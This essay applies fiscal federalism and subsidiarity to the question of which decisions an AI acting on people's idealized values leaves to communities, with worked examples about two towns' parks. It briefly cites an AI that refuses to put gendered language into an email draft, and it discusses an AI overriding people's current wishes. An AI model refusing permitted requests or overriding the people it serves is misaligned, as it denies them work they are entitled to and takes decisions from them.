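# Fiscal federalism and subsidiarity as rules for dividing decisions between an AI-run order and the communities inside it

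## What problem is a rule about spillovers meant to solve?

Fiscal federalism is the branch of public economics that studies how to divide taxing and spending decisions among levels of government, such as whether a town, a province or the national parliament runs the schools and pays for the flood walls. Countries divide these decisions very differently. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) reports that 55% of Canadian tax revenue went to governments below the national level in 2019. The average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was 20%.

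The best-known rule in fiscal federalism assigns each decision to the smallest body whose members bear all of its consequences. The economist Wallace Oates gave this idea its standard formal backing in 1972 with the decentralization theorem, which compares local choice with uniform central provision. Subsidiarity, a related principle in Catholic social teaching and European law, puts the burden of proof on the higher level.

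Economists developed this rule for governments staffed by people, but it might also be useful where the central authority is a very capable AI. Some researchers want such an AI to act on what people would want if they were wiser, which leaves open what, if anything, people as they are still get to decide.

### Acting on what people would want

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the right aims, and one of its oldest disputes is over which aims those are. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) uses the example of Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the request for box A Fred's decision, and the sense in which Fred still wants box B his volition. A friend who knows where the diamond is and gives Fred box A has done what he asked without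 helping him.

Extrapolating a person's volition means working out, from detailed knowledge of their mind, what they would choose after certain improvements. In Yudkowsky's account, the person would know more, think faster, be more the person they wish they were, and have grown up further in the company of others. In one example, Fred plans to kill Steve and gives a public-spirited reason for it. His real motive is hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he had less hatred in him, he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore counts the killing as Fred's decision but not as part of his volition.

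The full proposal, usually shortened to CEV, covers all of humankind. The AI extrapolates everybody and acts where the results cohere, which is to say where many people, improved in this way, would want the same thing and few would firmly oppose it. This isn't a head count. A strong and clear wish of 10% of humanity might counter a faint, confused preference of 60%. Yudkowsky also wants the extrapolation to be quicker to forbid than to command: a distant future self that we could barely understand may warn us off something, but needs far more agreement behind it before it can push us towards something. (Later in the same essay he demotes this from a built-in rule to one that the extrapolation might choose for itself.)

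A later restatement on the explanatory website Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, makes the point more simply. Nearly everyone, on reflection, would want not to be killed by an AI that turns all matter into paperclips, but people would probably go on disagreeing about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent the first outcome and not interfere with people's choice of toppings. Arbital also warns against giving CEV to the first advanced AI that anyone builds, since nobody is likely to get such a complicated goal right on the first attempt.

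The output of any such process is a set of *idealized values*, meaning what people would want if they were better informed, more reflective or otherwise improved. Their *current preferences* are what they want now. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) makes the case for a modest version of idealized values, in which an AI serves the preferences a person would have if informed and rational, and so avoids many mistakes that come from poor information and bad reasoning. The paper concedes that better information does little about wishes to harm oneself or others, so some further limit on the AI may be necessary.

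### The objection from people as they are

An AI that acts on idealized values will sometimes act against what the people in front of it are asking for, and Yudkowsky accepts this. A person's present wish counts for something in the extrapolation, but it can lose if their later self would predictably be appalled by it. He doesn't think human helpers should override people in this way. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should let it go, because people are bad at extrapolating one another and too fond of running other people's lives. Yudkowsky treats an AI differently because an enormously powerful wish-granter that explained the danger to Fred and then obeyed him anyway could kill him.

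That is a good argument about lethal wishes, but it is much weaker for wishes that are merely second-rate, as most are.

It also matters whose idealized values override a person's wishes. An AI might set aside what Fred wants now in favour of what Fred himself would want if he knew more. Under CEV, it might also set aside Fred's own idealized wishes in favour of what the rest of humankind would agree on if their wishes were idealized too. Yudkowsky accepts this risk, though he imagines discovering that he belongs to the 5% of people whose philosophy works out to strict libertarianism, and that he has thrown away the chance to free everyone else from collective control.

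Anyone who overrides Fred for the sake of a better Fred must decide which better Fred to serve. Yudkowsky admits that Fred's education could go several ways, that the resulting Freds would not all make the same choices, and that today's Fred might not recognize any of them. *Idealizing subjectivism* is the view that what you should value depends on what an idealized version of you would value. *On the limits of idealized values* treats this view with some sympathy but finds it circular in places and indeterminate in others, and doubts that it can provide a standard with special authority. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives a more extreme example, comparing a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a modern computer scientist who has a question about a mathematical game. If the hunter's idealized self turned out to resemble the scientist, an AI that served that self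 would arguably be serving someone else.

Consent is a separate worry. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) calls for AI systems that actively help people flourish, but warns that this can easily become paternalism. It distinguishes consented guidance, where users authorize a system to hold them to their own higher goals, from technocratic imposition, where somebody else defines or enforces those goals. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) has a partial safeguard, since the AI should shut down if people's extrapolated volitions reject the arrangement. But that consent comes from idealized versions of people, so the AI could continue even if the actual people object.

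*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) adds that whoever sets an AI's norms can subject people to standards they don't share. It gives the small example of an AI that refuses to put gendered language into an email draft because its alignment forbids it. The paper treats whoever sets the norms as the coercer and the AI as the means, and argues that actual coercion depends on background conditions. A user who dislikes one chatbot can switch to another. An order that covers everyone would presumably meet those conditions more easily.

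### A protected domain, and where its edge runs

One reply is to keep the AI and its idealized values but set aside a *protected domain*, a set of decisions in which current preferences prevail even where they conflict with those values.

An early form of the reply appears in the questions at the end of Yudkowsky's essay. A correspondent is uneasy that CEV could coerce people. Yudkowsky asks whether he wants a minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him, and the correspondent answers, "Not over me, but over themselves." Yudkowsky still refuses to write a bill of rights into the AI. He argues that anyone who does so decides for all of humanity, and that if he wrote down ten rights, he would expect to get at least three wrong. He adds that a collective procedure can later give power to individuals, but a procedure that starts from individuals can't return power to the collective.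 He also worries that an AI bound to each individual's own volition might take a six-month-old at its word, when only the parents have the idea that babies grow up.

He did expect the extrapolation to settle on a few background rules rather than manage every life, and he guessed that whatever replaced the starting procedure would include a bill of rights. He objects to drawing the fence beforehand. The point about irreversibility is serious, and it favours a fence that people can move. The point about error seems weaker, because a misplaced fence leads to mistakes near the fence, while an extrapolation with no fence around it can go wrong anywhere.

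More recent proposals do draw some boundaries in advance. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI to people's aspirations, sets a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that not even extrapolated wishes may override, and defers to pluralism above it. Laukkonen and colleagues want "individual users and communities" to keep choosing what an AI pursues. But communities overlap, and Fred, his household, his town and his country cannot all have the final say over the same park.

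The reply needs a rule for drawing the line that doesn't depend on whether a choice is wise or on how insistently people claim it as their own business. If the AI consulted its idealized values each time to decide whether a choice deserved protection, Fred's choices would be safe only as long as the AI agreed with them. If people could claim whatever they liked as their own business, a town could claim a right to empty its sewers into the river.

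The most famous candidate is John Stuart Mill's harm principle. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill holds that society may force a member of a civilized community to do something against his will only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, physical or moral, is not reason enough. The principle covers the moral pressure of public opinion as well as legal punishment. Applied to an AI, it would let Fred decide what he eats, reads and believes, even if the AI could show that a wiser Fred would choose differently.

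Mill's stated subject is the power of society over the individual, so his principle draws one line, between a person and everybody else. Many decisions concern groups in between. Whether a town turns its meadow into a football pitch affects many people, so no single resident can claim the decision as his alone. But the "others" might be his street, his town, the region, the country or the human race, each inside the next, and the principle gives no way to choose among them. Harm is also an awkward test for such decisions, because somebody who loses a favourite walk to the pitch has a stake in the decision whether or not anyone would call the loss a harm.

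### Two towns and their parks

Two imaginary neighboring towns, Alder and Birch, are enough to introduce the economists' vocabulary. Each has a park, and people from both towns use both.

A *unit* is any body that can hold a decision: a person, a household, a town, a country, a voluntary community such as a monastery, or the whole world. Alder and each household in it are units. Alder's park is a *local public good*, something everyone in a unit enjoys at the same level. If the gardeners let the grass grow, it grows for all of Alder. Agrawal and colleagues point out that this is a simplification, since schools and policing often vary from one part of a city to another.

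A *spillover* is a benefit or cost of a unit's decision that falls on people outside the unit. The *spillover scope* of a decision is the set of people its effects reach. Decisions about the same park can differ in scope. The colour of the benches affects hardly anyone outside Alder, the size of the park affects both towns, and draining the pond into the river affects every town downstream.

Suppose Alder could enlarge its park at a cost of 100, and the extra space would be worth 80 to Alder's residents and 50 to Birch's. If Alder's council counts only its own residents, it will reject the plan, even though the two towns together would gain 130. Agrawal and colleagues, crediting Oates, give the general result that governments weighing only local benefits and costs provide too little when benefits spill over. When costs spill over, they provide too much. If summer concerts cost Alder 10 to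 stage, give its residents 30 worth of pleasure and cause Birch 40 worth of lost sleep, Alder will hold them and leave the two towns together 20 worse off.

To *internalize* a spillover is to draw a unit, or set a price, so that those who decide bear all the effects of the decision. The towns could set up a joint parks board, which would see the whole 130 and build. Or a government above them both could offer Alder a matching grant, a subsidy that pays a fixed share of what a unit spends on something that also benefits outsiders. Birch gets 50 of the 130 in benefits, about 38%, so let the grant cover 38% of the bill. Alder then pays about 62 for something worth 80 to it, and builds. The same percentage works whatever the price of the project. Alder's part of a cost $C$ is

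$$\frac{80}{130}\,C,$$

which is less than 80 exactly when $C$ is less than 130. For the concerts, a charge of 40 does the job.

Both remedies have drawbacks. A joint board that took over the parks entirely would give Birch a vote on Alder's benches, and the grant depends on someone knowing that the figure for Birch is 50.

Suppose the same two towns belong to an order run by an AI. The people of Alder want a football pitch in one corner of their park, but the AI has good reason to think they would prefer wildflowers if they were better informed. If only people from Alder use that corner, Alder gets its pitch. If walkers from Birch use it too, people from both towns decide together, based on what they want now, and the AI's view about wildflowers still doesn't decide it. A plan to breed a dangerous new virus at a laboratory in Birch would be different, because the virus could spread beyond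 any one town or country.

The rule gives each decision to the smallest unit that contains all of its spillovers, and the current preferences of that unit's members settle it. The *top tier*, meaning the AI and any institutions that oversee it, decides only when the spillovers extend beyond every smaller unit, and then according to idealized values. Otherwise, it only helps units internalize their spillovers.

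## What does Oates's decentralization theorem prove?

Oates's decentralization theorem proves less than the rule economists use it to defend. He showed that local provision does at least as well as uniform central provision if there are no spillovers between communities and the central government has no cost advantage. The theorem doesn't establish where their borders should be.

### The conditions and the proof

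The theorem concerns a good, such as parks, that separate units enjoy in separate amounts, and it has four conditions:

- Residents of each unit benefit only from their own unit's parks, so there are no spillovers.
- An acre of park costs the same whether the local or the central government builds it, so there are no savings from scale.
- Each local government builds the Pareto-efficient amount for its own residents, meaning that no change to the amount could make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. For a park, this is the size at which one more acre would be worth exactly what it costs, once its value to every resident has gone into the sum.
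- The central government builds the same amount in every unit.

When all four hold, local provision is at least as efficient as any uniform amount that the central government could pick.

The proof is short. Let $B_i(g)$ be the total benefit that the residents of unit $i$ get from $g$ acres, and $C_i(g)$ the cost of those acres. With no spillovers, $B_i$ depends only on what happens in unit $i$. With no savings from scale, $C_i$ is the same whoever does the building. So each unit has a single net benefit, $N_i(g) = B_i(g) - C_i(g)$, which applies to both arrangements. The local government picks $g_i^*$, the amount that makes $N_i$ as large as possible. For any uniform amount $\bar g$, it follows that

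$$N_i(g_i^*) \ge N_i(\bar g) \quad \text{for every unit } i,$$

and adding up over all the units gives

$$\sum_i N_i(g_i^*) \ge \sum_i N_i(\bar g).$$

The two totals are equal only if $\bar g$ is a best amount for every unit. If each unit has only one best amount, that amount must be the same for all of them.

The theorem's conclusion depends almost entirely on its conditions. Oates assumed, and did not prove, that local governments choose well for their residents, so the theorem does not apply to a council that builds a golf course for the mayor's friends.

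The uniformity assumption puts the central government at a disadvantage. If it could provide a different amount in each unit, it could copy every local choice and do equally well, so critics of the theorem have concentrated on this assumption. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, accepts that a fully informed central government could, in principle, do this. He thinks it unlikely because central agencies don't know what each place wants, and because political pressure for equal treatment would make it hard for them to act on that knowledge if they had it.

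If benefits cross a border, the proof fails at its first step, because Birch's net benefit depends on what Alder builds. Choosing the best amount for each town separately then no longer gives the best total. Local provision may still be better than uniform provision, but the theorem no longer guarantees it, so someone has to compare the two.

Spillovers can come from tax policy as well as from parks that outsiders visit. Oates gives the example of a local government that cuts taxes to revive a depressed economy. Residents spend most of the extra money on things made elsewhere, so the town bears the cost and its neighbours get much of the stimulus. He leaves this kind of policy mainly to the central government.

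Taxes can also spill over when one region raises its tax on capital, because some capital moves away and adds to the tax revenue of other regions. In *Optimal Fiscal Federalism in the Presence of Tax Competition*, Janeba and Wilson (2010) compare the standard result that regions competing for capital tax too little and provide too few services with a central government that serves a bare majority of regions at the expense of the rest. In their main model, it is always best to leave at least some services with the regions, because a region that provides only a few services needs only a low tax and so has little reason to worry about driving capital away. But when regions can top up what the central government gives them, complete centralization is sometimes best.

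The theorem also takes the population of each unit as given. Bloch and Zenginobuz (2011), in *Oates' Decentralization Theorem with Household Mobility*, let some residents move between two identical towns after the towns have set their taxes. Easier movement makes the towns compete harder and provide less, which favours central provision. Mobility doesn't change what the towns provide when a good benefits only the town that pays for it or benefits both towns equally. Bloch and Zenginobuz point out that mobility and decentralization have nevertheless both risen in recent decades. They attribute this to politics rather than to careful thought about which level should provide what.

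### Fitting the borders to the benefits

One way to restore the theorem's first condition is to redraw the units until nothing spills over between them. The economist Mancur Olson named this idea in *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"* (1969). *Fiscal Federalism and Political Decision Structures* defines fiscal equivalence as a match between the area that benefits from a policy and the territory of the government that runs and pays for it.

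The territory that decides can be too small or too large. If it is too small, some of the benefits go to outsiders, whom the council ignores, as Alder's council did when it turned down the bigger park. For the opposite case, suppose a park would cost 100 and be worth 130 to the people of Alder, who make up a tenth of their county. If the whole county votes on the park and shares the bill, nine in ten voters would pay for something they never use, and they might well reject it. Fiscal equivalence therefore counts against some central decisions as well as some local ones.

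Taken literally, it calls for a separate unit for each kind of good. Musgrave (1971), in *Economics of Fiscal Federalism*, pointed out that services differ in how far their benefits reach, so matching borders to benefits would produce different but overlapping jurisdictions. Alder might share a parks board with Birch and a flood authority with every town on the river, but have its own school district. Fred, his household, his town and his country can coexist this way, each with the final say over different things. The drawback is the large number of boards, each of which needs officials, money and attentive voters.

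Even in theory, it is often hard to say where a benefit ends. Tiebout (1961), in *An Economic Theory of Fiscal Decentralization*, distinguishes between patrol cars, which protect everyone in a precinct about equally, and air-raid sirens, which protect people less the further away they live. He also notes that only some spillovers add up. If one town sprays against mosquitoes, its neighbour has fewer mosquitoes too, and fewer still if both towns spray. But a man who lives ten miles from a hospital gets no better emergency cover if the next town builds a second one, also ten miles from his house.

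Tiebout works through fire stations with made-up figures. A station is worth $100 to a resident in the first mile around it, and $10 less with each further mile. Small districts mean that the city has to pay for many stations, while large ones leave people on the edge with poor protection. The surplus of value over cost peaks at about $41.70 per resident when each station serves people up to six miles away. A resident seven miles from a station would still value it at $40, so the best border runs through the middle of the people who benefit. (He would have another station five miles away on the other side.)

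Sometimes the cost of providing a service, rather than its benefits, determines the best border. In Tiebout's police example, a given level of protection costs each resident $60 if the precinct covers one square mile, $42 if it covers five and $127 if it covers nine. Patrols protect everyone in the precinct equally whatever its size, so five square miles is best only because patrols cost each resident the least there.

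Oates's version of the rule is looser than Olson's. He recommends assigning a service to the lowest level of government that encompasses its benefits and costs, so the unit can be larger than the group that benefits when no existing unit fits exactly. He calls this a rough guideline rather than a blueprint, and warns that a service that is local in one country may be provincial or even national in another.

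### Two towns with numbers

Alder and Birch can show how much is at stake in the choice between local and uniform provision. Simpson (2020), in *Centralized versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods*, a set of slides for a Columbia University course, sets out a convenient model that comes from the economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate. Treat each town as if it had one typical resident. The resident of town $i$ gets

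$$x_i + m_i\left[(1-k)\ln g_i + k \ln g_j\right].$$

Here $x_i$ is the money left after tax, $g_i$ is the number of acres of park in the resident's own town, and $g_j$ is the number in the other town. The valuation $m_i$ measures how much the resident cares about parks. The share $k$, which runs from 0 to 1/2, is the part of the benefit that comes from the other town's parks. The logarithm makes each extra acre worth less than the one before.

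Let an acre cost 1, and let parks matter more in Alder, with a valuation of 3, than in Birch, with a valuation of 1. Leaving out the money that the towns start with, which is the same in every case, their total welfare is

$$W = [3(1-k)+k]\ln g_A + [(1-k)+3k]\ln g_B - g_A - g_B.$$

The totals below are all negative, but only the differences between them matter, because the zero point of a logarithm is arbitrary. Each unit of money adds one to the total, so a difference of 0.5 is worth half the price of an acre.

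Without spillovers, $k = 0$. One more acre is worth $3/g_A$ to Alder, whose council builds until this value falls to the price of 1, at three acres. Birch's council stops at one acre. Total welfare is $3\ln 3 - 4$, or −0.704. A central government that has to treat the towns alike does best with two acres each, which gives $4\ln 2 - 4$, or −1.227. Alder then has one acre less than it wants to pay for, and Birch has one more. Uniform provision lowers total welfare by 0.523, consistent with the theorem.

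Uniform provision would just make up for that loss, even without spillovers, if the central government could build parks for about 12% less than the towns.

Now suppose a fifth of each town's benefit comes from the other's parks, so that $k = 0.2$. Alder's council counts only 80% of its residents' benefit when it decides about its own parks, because the other 20% depends on Birch. It builds 2.4 acres, and Birch's council builds 0.8. Welfare under local choice falls to −1.236, slightly below the −1.227 that uniform provision of two acres each still gives.

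Both are well short of the best plan. An acre in Alder is worth $2.6/g_A$ to the two towns together, and an acre in Birch is worth $1.4/g_B$, so the best plan has 2.6 acres in Alder and 1.4 in Birch, which gives welfare of −1.045. The table shows the three figures for a range of spillovers.

| Share of benefit from the other town's parks ($k$) | Local choice | Uniform provision | Best tailored plan |
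|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.704 | −1.227 | −0.704 |
| 0.1 | −0.945 | −1.227 | −0.898 |
| 0.2 | −1.236 | −1.227 | −1.045 |
| 0.3 | −1.590 | −1.227 | −1.147 |
| 0.5 | −2.575 | −1.227 | −1.227 |

Even the best plan gets worse as the spillover grows. This is a quirk of the model, in which a spillover creates no new benefit and only makes people care less about their own parks and more about their neighbours'. When $k$ reaches one half, everyone cares equally about both parks, so the best plan gives each town two acres and requiring uniformity does no harm.

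Local and uniform provision give equal welfare when $k$ is about 0.197. Simpson gives a general argument that there is exactly one such point whenever the towns' tastes differ. Welfare under uniform provision doesn't depend on $k$, while welfare under local choice falls steadily as $k$ rises. Local choice gives higher welfare at $k = 0$ and lower welfare at $k = 0.5$, so the two are equal at exactly one value of $k$ in between.

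The spillover at which local and central provision do equally well depends on how much the towns' tastes differ. It is about 0.08 with valuations of 2.2 and 1.8, and about 0.15 with 2.5 and 1.5. If the towns have identical tastes, uniformity does no harm and any spillover favours the centre. Even valuations of 3.5 and 0.5 raise the break-even spillover only to about 0.20, because Alder's residents then care a great deal about Birch's parks, and Birch builds very little for them to enjoy.

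The model assumes that everyone in a town is alike, which is false. *On the Optimal Allocation of Responsibilities* drops that assumption and similarly concludes that local provision yields more when spillovers are relatively small and local tastes differ fairly widely.

### Paying a council to count its neighbours

At $k = 0.2$, the choice between local and uniform provision hardly matters, since they differ by 0.009 and both fall more than 0.18 short of the best plan. To reach that plan, Alder's parks must grow from 2.4 acres to 2.6 and Birch's from 0.8 to 1.4. The central government can achieve this by offering matching grants, without taking over either decision.

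If a grant covers a share $s_i$ of the cost, town $i$'s council pays only $1 - s_i$ for each acre. It builds until the next acre is worth that much to its own residents, which happens at $m_i(1-k)/(1-s_i)$ acres. Setting this equal to the best amount gives

$$s_i = \frac{k\,m_j}{(1-k)\,m_i + k\,m_j}.$$

This is the share of the value of an extra acre that goes to the other town. It is 0.2/2.6, or about 8%, for Alder and 0.6/1.4, or about 43%, for Birch. Agrawal and colleagues, following Oates, explain that the rate should rise with the spillover. Here the spillover share is 20% in both towns, but Birch's right rate is more than five times Alder's. Birch needs the larger grant because Alder cares much more about parks than Birch does.

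The grants cost 0.8 in total, with 0.2 going to Alder and 0.6 to Birch, and whether both towns gain depends on how they divide that cost. If they split it evenly, both end up better off than with no grants. If each town pays for the other's grant, because it enjoys the other's parks, Alder pays 0.6 and ends up worse off than with no grants, even though the two towns together are better off.

Grants are attractive for a protected domain because they change what a choice costs but leave the decision to the community. Birch's residents still decide according to their current preferences. If they see the subsidized price and would rather have a small park and a swimming pool, they get both.

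The weakness of these grants is that the central government must know the spillover share and both towns' valuations to set them. If it mixed up the towns and gave 43% to Alder and 8% to Birch, total welfare would be −1.536, much worse than with no grants. It can't simply ask the councils for their valuations either. Koethenbuerger (2007), in *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"*, notes that local governments have a reason to misrepresent their preferences if they expect the central government to adjust its policy in response. He thinks this applies most to places that care little for the good, which would become large net contributors if they answered truthfully.

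A cruder grant requires less information. Suppose the central government knows only that the spillover share is 20%, and pays 20% of the cost in both towns. Alder then builds three acres and Birch one, and welfare is −1.144. This recovers about half of the welfare lost under local choice and is well above the result under uniform provision. In this example, the central government does better by subsidizing local decisions it knows little about than by making them itself.

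Under some conditions, towns can deal with spillovers efficiently without central help. Agrawal and colleagues describe a model in which two communities care about migration between them. Each voluntarily pays the other to prevent migration that neither wants, and these payments turn out to correct for spillovers from public goods such as parks as well. In another model, communities tax mobile capital that pollutes. A community is normally tempted to cut such a tax to attract investment, but here a higher tax also drives away some pollution, only part of which drifts back over the border. The two incentives cancel out, and the result is efficient. Agrawal and colleagues regard both models as exceptions to the general view that spillovers cause inefficiency, and the second in particular depends on a precise balance. Still, a spillover alone doesn't prove that a higher government has to act.

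### When a bigger spillover helps the towns

In the example with logarithms, every increase in the spillover improves uniform provision relative to local provision. Koethenbuerger found that when spillovers are small and demand is of the right kind, an increase can instead add to the advantage that local provision already has.

His model has two regions that differ in how much they value a public good. The central government must treat them alike, and governments at both levels try to do their best for residents. The model differs from the example above mainly in how spillovers work. Each region enjoys its own acres of park plus a fraction $\alpha$ of its neighbour's, so a region with $g_i$ acres next to one with $g_j$ has the use of $g_i + \alpha g_j$. A bigger spillover is now a real gain, because people get more out of parks that already exist, but it also gives them a reason to build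 less and rely on their neighbours.

How much the country gains from a rise in $\alpha$ depends on how much park there is to share. Koethenbuerger shows that the gap between welfare under central provision, $W^c$, and welfare under local provision, $W^d$, changes according to

$$\frac{d(W^c - W^d)}{d\alpha} = \frac{2\tilde g - (\bar g_h + \bar g_l)}{1+\alpha},$$

where $\tilde g$ is the uniform amount that each region gets from the central government, and $\bar g_h$ and $\bar g_l$ are the amounts that the keener and the less keen region choose for themselves. If the regions together build more than the central government would, the right-hand side is negative and a bigger spillover benefits local provision more.

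The regions can build more in total than the central government if demand is more elastic than in the logarithmic example. In that example, without spillovers, Alder and Birch chose three acres and one, and the central government chose two for each, so the totals were the same. When demand is more elastic, the value of an extra acre falls more slowly as the park grows. The keener region then wants a very large park, while the central government aims at average tastes and builds a moderate-sized park in each region.

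Suppose the valuations are again 3 and 1, but the benefit of $G$ acres is $2\sqrt{G}$ times the valuation. Without spillovers, Alder now builds nine acres and Birch builds one, for a total of ten. Uniform provision gives each town four acres, for a total of eight. Welfare is 10 under local choice and 8 under uniform provision.

If $\alpha$ rises to 0.1, Birch's residents get the equivalent of 0.9 acres from Alder's park, so their council cuts its own park to about a tenth of an acre. Alder's park stays at almost nine acres. People in both towns enjoy as much park as before, but the combined bill falls from 10 to 9.09, so welfare under local choice rises to 10.91. The central government responds to the spillover by building slightly more, 4.4 acres in each town, which brings welfare under central choice to 8.8. The advantage of local choice grows from 2 to about 2.11.

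Birch is free-riding on Alder here, and the outcome is still not the best possible, because neither council considers the other's residents. The spillover makes uniform provision even worse by comparison.

Koethenbuerger notes that the result requires small spillovers and sufficiently elastic demand. Logarithmic demand is not elastic enough. His analysis also covers only cases where both regions build something. With these valuations, Birch stops building once $\alpha$ reaches one ninth, and the formula no longer applies.

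Koethenbuerger proves that a rise in spillovers can favour local provision only where local provision is already ahead. Once central provision has caught up, any further rise adds to its lead. The old advice to provide locally when spillovers are small and centrally when they are large therefore holds in his model, even though some increases in spillovers strengthen the case for local control. In this model, an official who learns that a spillover is larger than everyone thought may have a reason to move the decision up, but never a new reason to move it down.

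Koethenbuerger doubts that even the single crossing point would hold in every model. If local provision had another defect besides ignoring outsiders, or if the central government had another advantage, central provision might be better when spillovers are small, worse when they are somewhat larger, and better again when they are larger still. He leaves that analysis to later work.

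## What does subsidiarity add to a rule about spillovers?

If a government knows how large a spillover is, it can work out whether Alder and Birch should choose the size of their own parks. Often nobody knows, and Oates's theorem has no default for that situation. Subsidiarity provides one, and it also covers what a higher government owes the towns it leaves in charge, which the theorem leaves open.

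*Subsidiarity* (Follesdal, 2025) defines the principle as a presumption that powers stay with the more local unit unless a more central body would achieve certain objectives more efficiently or effectively. People have also used the word for other ideas, some of which conflict.

### From Althusius to Article 5(3)

Johannes Althusius, a Calvinist thinker whose *Politica* dates from 1603, pictured society as a set of associations that provide support (*subsidia* in Latin) to the people in them. *The Principle of Subsidiarity as a Constitutional Principle* (Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli, 2015) explains that these associations form a state by agreement, and that the state coordinates them with their consent. The state may pursue only what every association considers an improvement on its present position, which in effect gives each a veto. Where there was no agreement on religion, Althusius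 advised rulers who couldn't safely suppress a dissenting faith to tolerate it.

The Catholic version of subsidiarity gives nobody a veto. Leo XIII introduced its early form in *Rerum Novarum* (1891), and Pius XI developed it in *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931), which he directed against fascism. The popes wanted to protect families and associations from an overbearing state, but they also objected to the exploitation of the poor. So the state should usually hold back, but must step in when the public good is under threat, for instance when one class suffers. The central authority may even interpret the principle. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli point out that this suits a Church whose members share a purpose and accept a hierarchy, but it is much less suitable for people who disagree about both.

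The principle has been part of European Union law since at least the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, and its present wording is in Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union. The Article does not cover areas where the Union alone has the power to act. In other areas, the Union may act only if member states cannot sufficiently achieve the objectives of the proposed action, whether at national, regional or local level, and the Union can achieve them better because of the action's scale or effects. Even then, it may go only as far as those conditions justify.

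Suppose the Union proposes a law to clean up rivers, and everyone agrees that it would be enough for 80% of rivers to reach a certain standard. If the member states would get 85% of their rivers there by themselves, the Union may not act, even if its own law would get 95% there. It also may not act if the states would get 60% there and its law only 50%. It may act if the states would get 60% there and its law would get 95%.

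Simply comparing results would have given the Union the decision in the 85% case. The Article departs from the economists' rule by letting a lower level keep a decision if it does well enough, even when the higher level would do better.

The result then depends largely on who defines "enough" and who picks the objective. If the Union's stated aim is cleaner rivers, member states may well achieve it alone. But if the aim is identical river rules in every country, no state can achieve it alone, and the proposal passes both tests almost by definition. Gareth Davies, a critic quoted by Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli, complained that subsidiarity takes the Community's goals as given and "simply asks who should be the one to do the implementing work."

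They also find a gap in the requirement that the Union do better than the member states. On a strict reading, the Union meets this requirement if it could reach the objective, however unlikely it is to succeed. A common environmental standard may end up lower than the one Germany would have set for itself, and the overall result may be worse than with no common standard.

The Union has to give public reasons for its claims, and national parliaments can object. But the Article mostly protects countries. It restrains the Union from taking over French decisions but lets France make them all in Paris. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli think this unduly favors states, since most of the traditions behind subsidiarity give no special reason to stop at the state.

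### Four claims under one name

People who appeal to subsidiarity may mean that local decisions produce better results, that the higher level must show why it should decide, that the higher level must help the lower level, or that self-government is valuable in itself.

The claim about results adds nothing to the spillover rule, because Oates and Olson made the same claim. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli call it economic federalism. It allows the centre to overrule a unit that free-rides on the others, which Althusius would not have accepted.

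The burden of proof matters when the evidence is poor. In the logarithmic example with Alder and Birch, local choice beats uniform provision by 0.282 if a tenth of each town's benefit comes from the other's parks. If the share is three tenths, uniform provision wins by 0.363. If officials think these two shares are equally likely, uniform provision is better on average by about 0.04, so a rule that only compared averages would take decisions about parks away from the towns. Officials who had to prove that centralizing was better could not do so, because they would see an even chance that it would make things worse.

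So the burden of proof causes a loss, here 0.04 on average. That loss may be worth accepting if decisions move up more easily than they come back down. Suppose the figures are yearly, and a year's experience would reveal the true spillover. If the towns kept their parks for that year and the spillover turned out to be large, they would lose 0.363 once and then hand the parks over. If the central government took the parks, found that the spillover was small and kept them anyway, the loss would be 0.282 every year. This argument no longer holds where towns are as reluctant to give up powers as central governments are.

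Follesdal compares the presumption with some alternatives. A constitution can list who decides what, or it can leave anything unlisted to the centre. It can also follow the *all-affected principle*, under which the people a decision affects should make it. The spillover rule resembles this principle, which some writers call subsidiarity. Follesdal distinguishes the principle from subsidiarity with good reason, because who is affected is a question of fact, while a presumption is an instruction for when the facts are in doubt.

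The duty to help applies even where no spillover exists. Suppose Alder is too poor to hire a maths teacher, and only its own children are affected. A central government that followed only the spillover rule would have no reason to contribute. Under subsidiarity, it would owe Alder some help while leaving Alder to run the school. An article on the website E-International Relations describes this as a positive duty to support people's capacity to govern themselves, alongside a negative duty not to interfere needlessly.

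Follesdal finds a similar idea in the work of Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BC. Responsibility for people who couldn't look after themselves fell first to the family, then to the community, and then to the ruler. But the ruler had to keep granaries for the destitute and not tax people so heavily that they couldn't carry out their own duties.

Da Silva and Weinstock note in *Subsidiarity as a Normative Political Concept* that most definitions apply the presumption in favor of local control only to units capable of dealing with the problem. Without a duty to help those units, a central government could drain a town's budget through taxes and then take over its school on the ground that the town couldn't run it.

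Some writers think it is good for a community to run its own affairs even if someone else would run them better. According to Da Silva (2023), in *Subsidiarity and the Allocation of Governmental Powers*, the legal philosopher John Finnis thinks the goods of community life can justify subsidiarity even when it is inefficient. Drew and Grant, who work on local government, object to treating subsidiarity as a way for governments to respond better to residents' preferences, because they think this removes its moral foundations, human dignity and the common good.

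Follesdal gives less weight to communities as such. All the justifications for subsidiarity he examines rest on the interests of individuals, and he finds versions that promote those interests more convincing than versions that mainly protect local units from interference. On his view, Alder's self-government matters because of what it does for Alder's residents, which leaves open how much it would matter if an AI would make better choices for them.

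### Who can hold power, and who should hold this one

A people's claim to govern itself does not establish that it should make a particular decision, though the two are easy to confuse. Barber (2005), in *The Limited Modesty of Subsidiarity*, contrasts the European principle with national self-determination, which he calls a rival doctrine. Da Silva explains the difference most clearly. A claim to self-determination rests on some feature of a group, such as a distinct culture, that makes it a suitable holder of power. Which of the suitable groups should get a particular power is a separate question of allocation.

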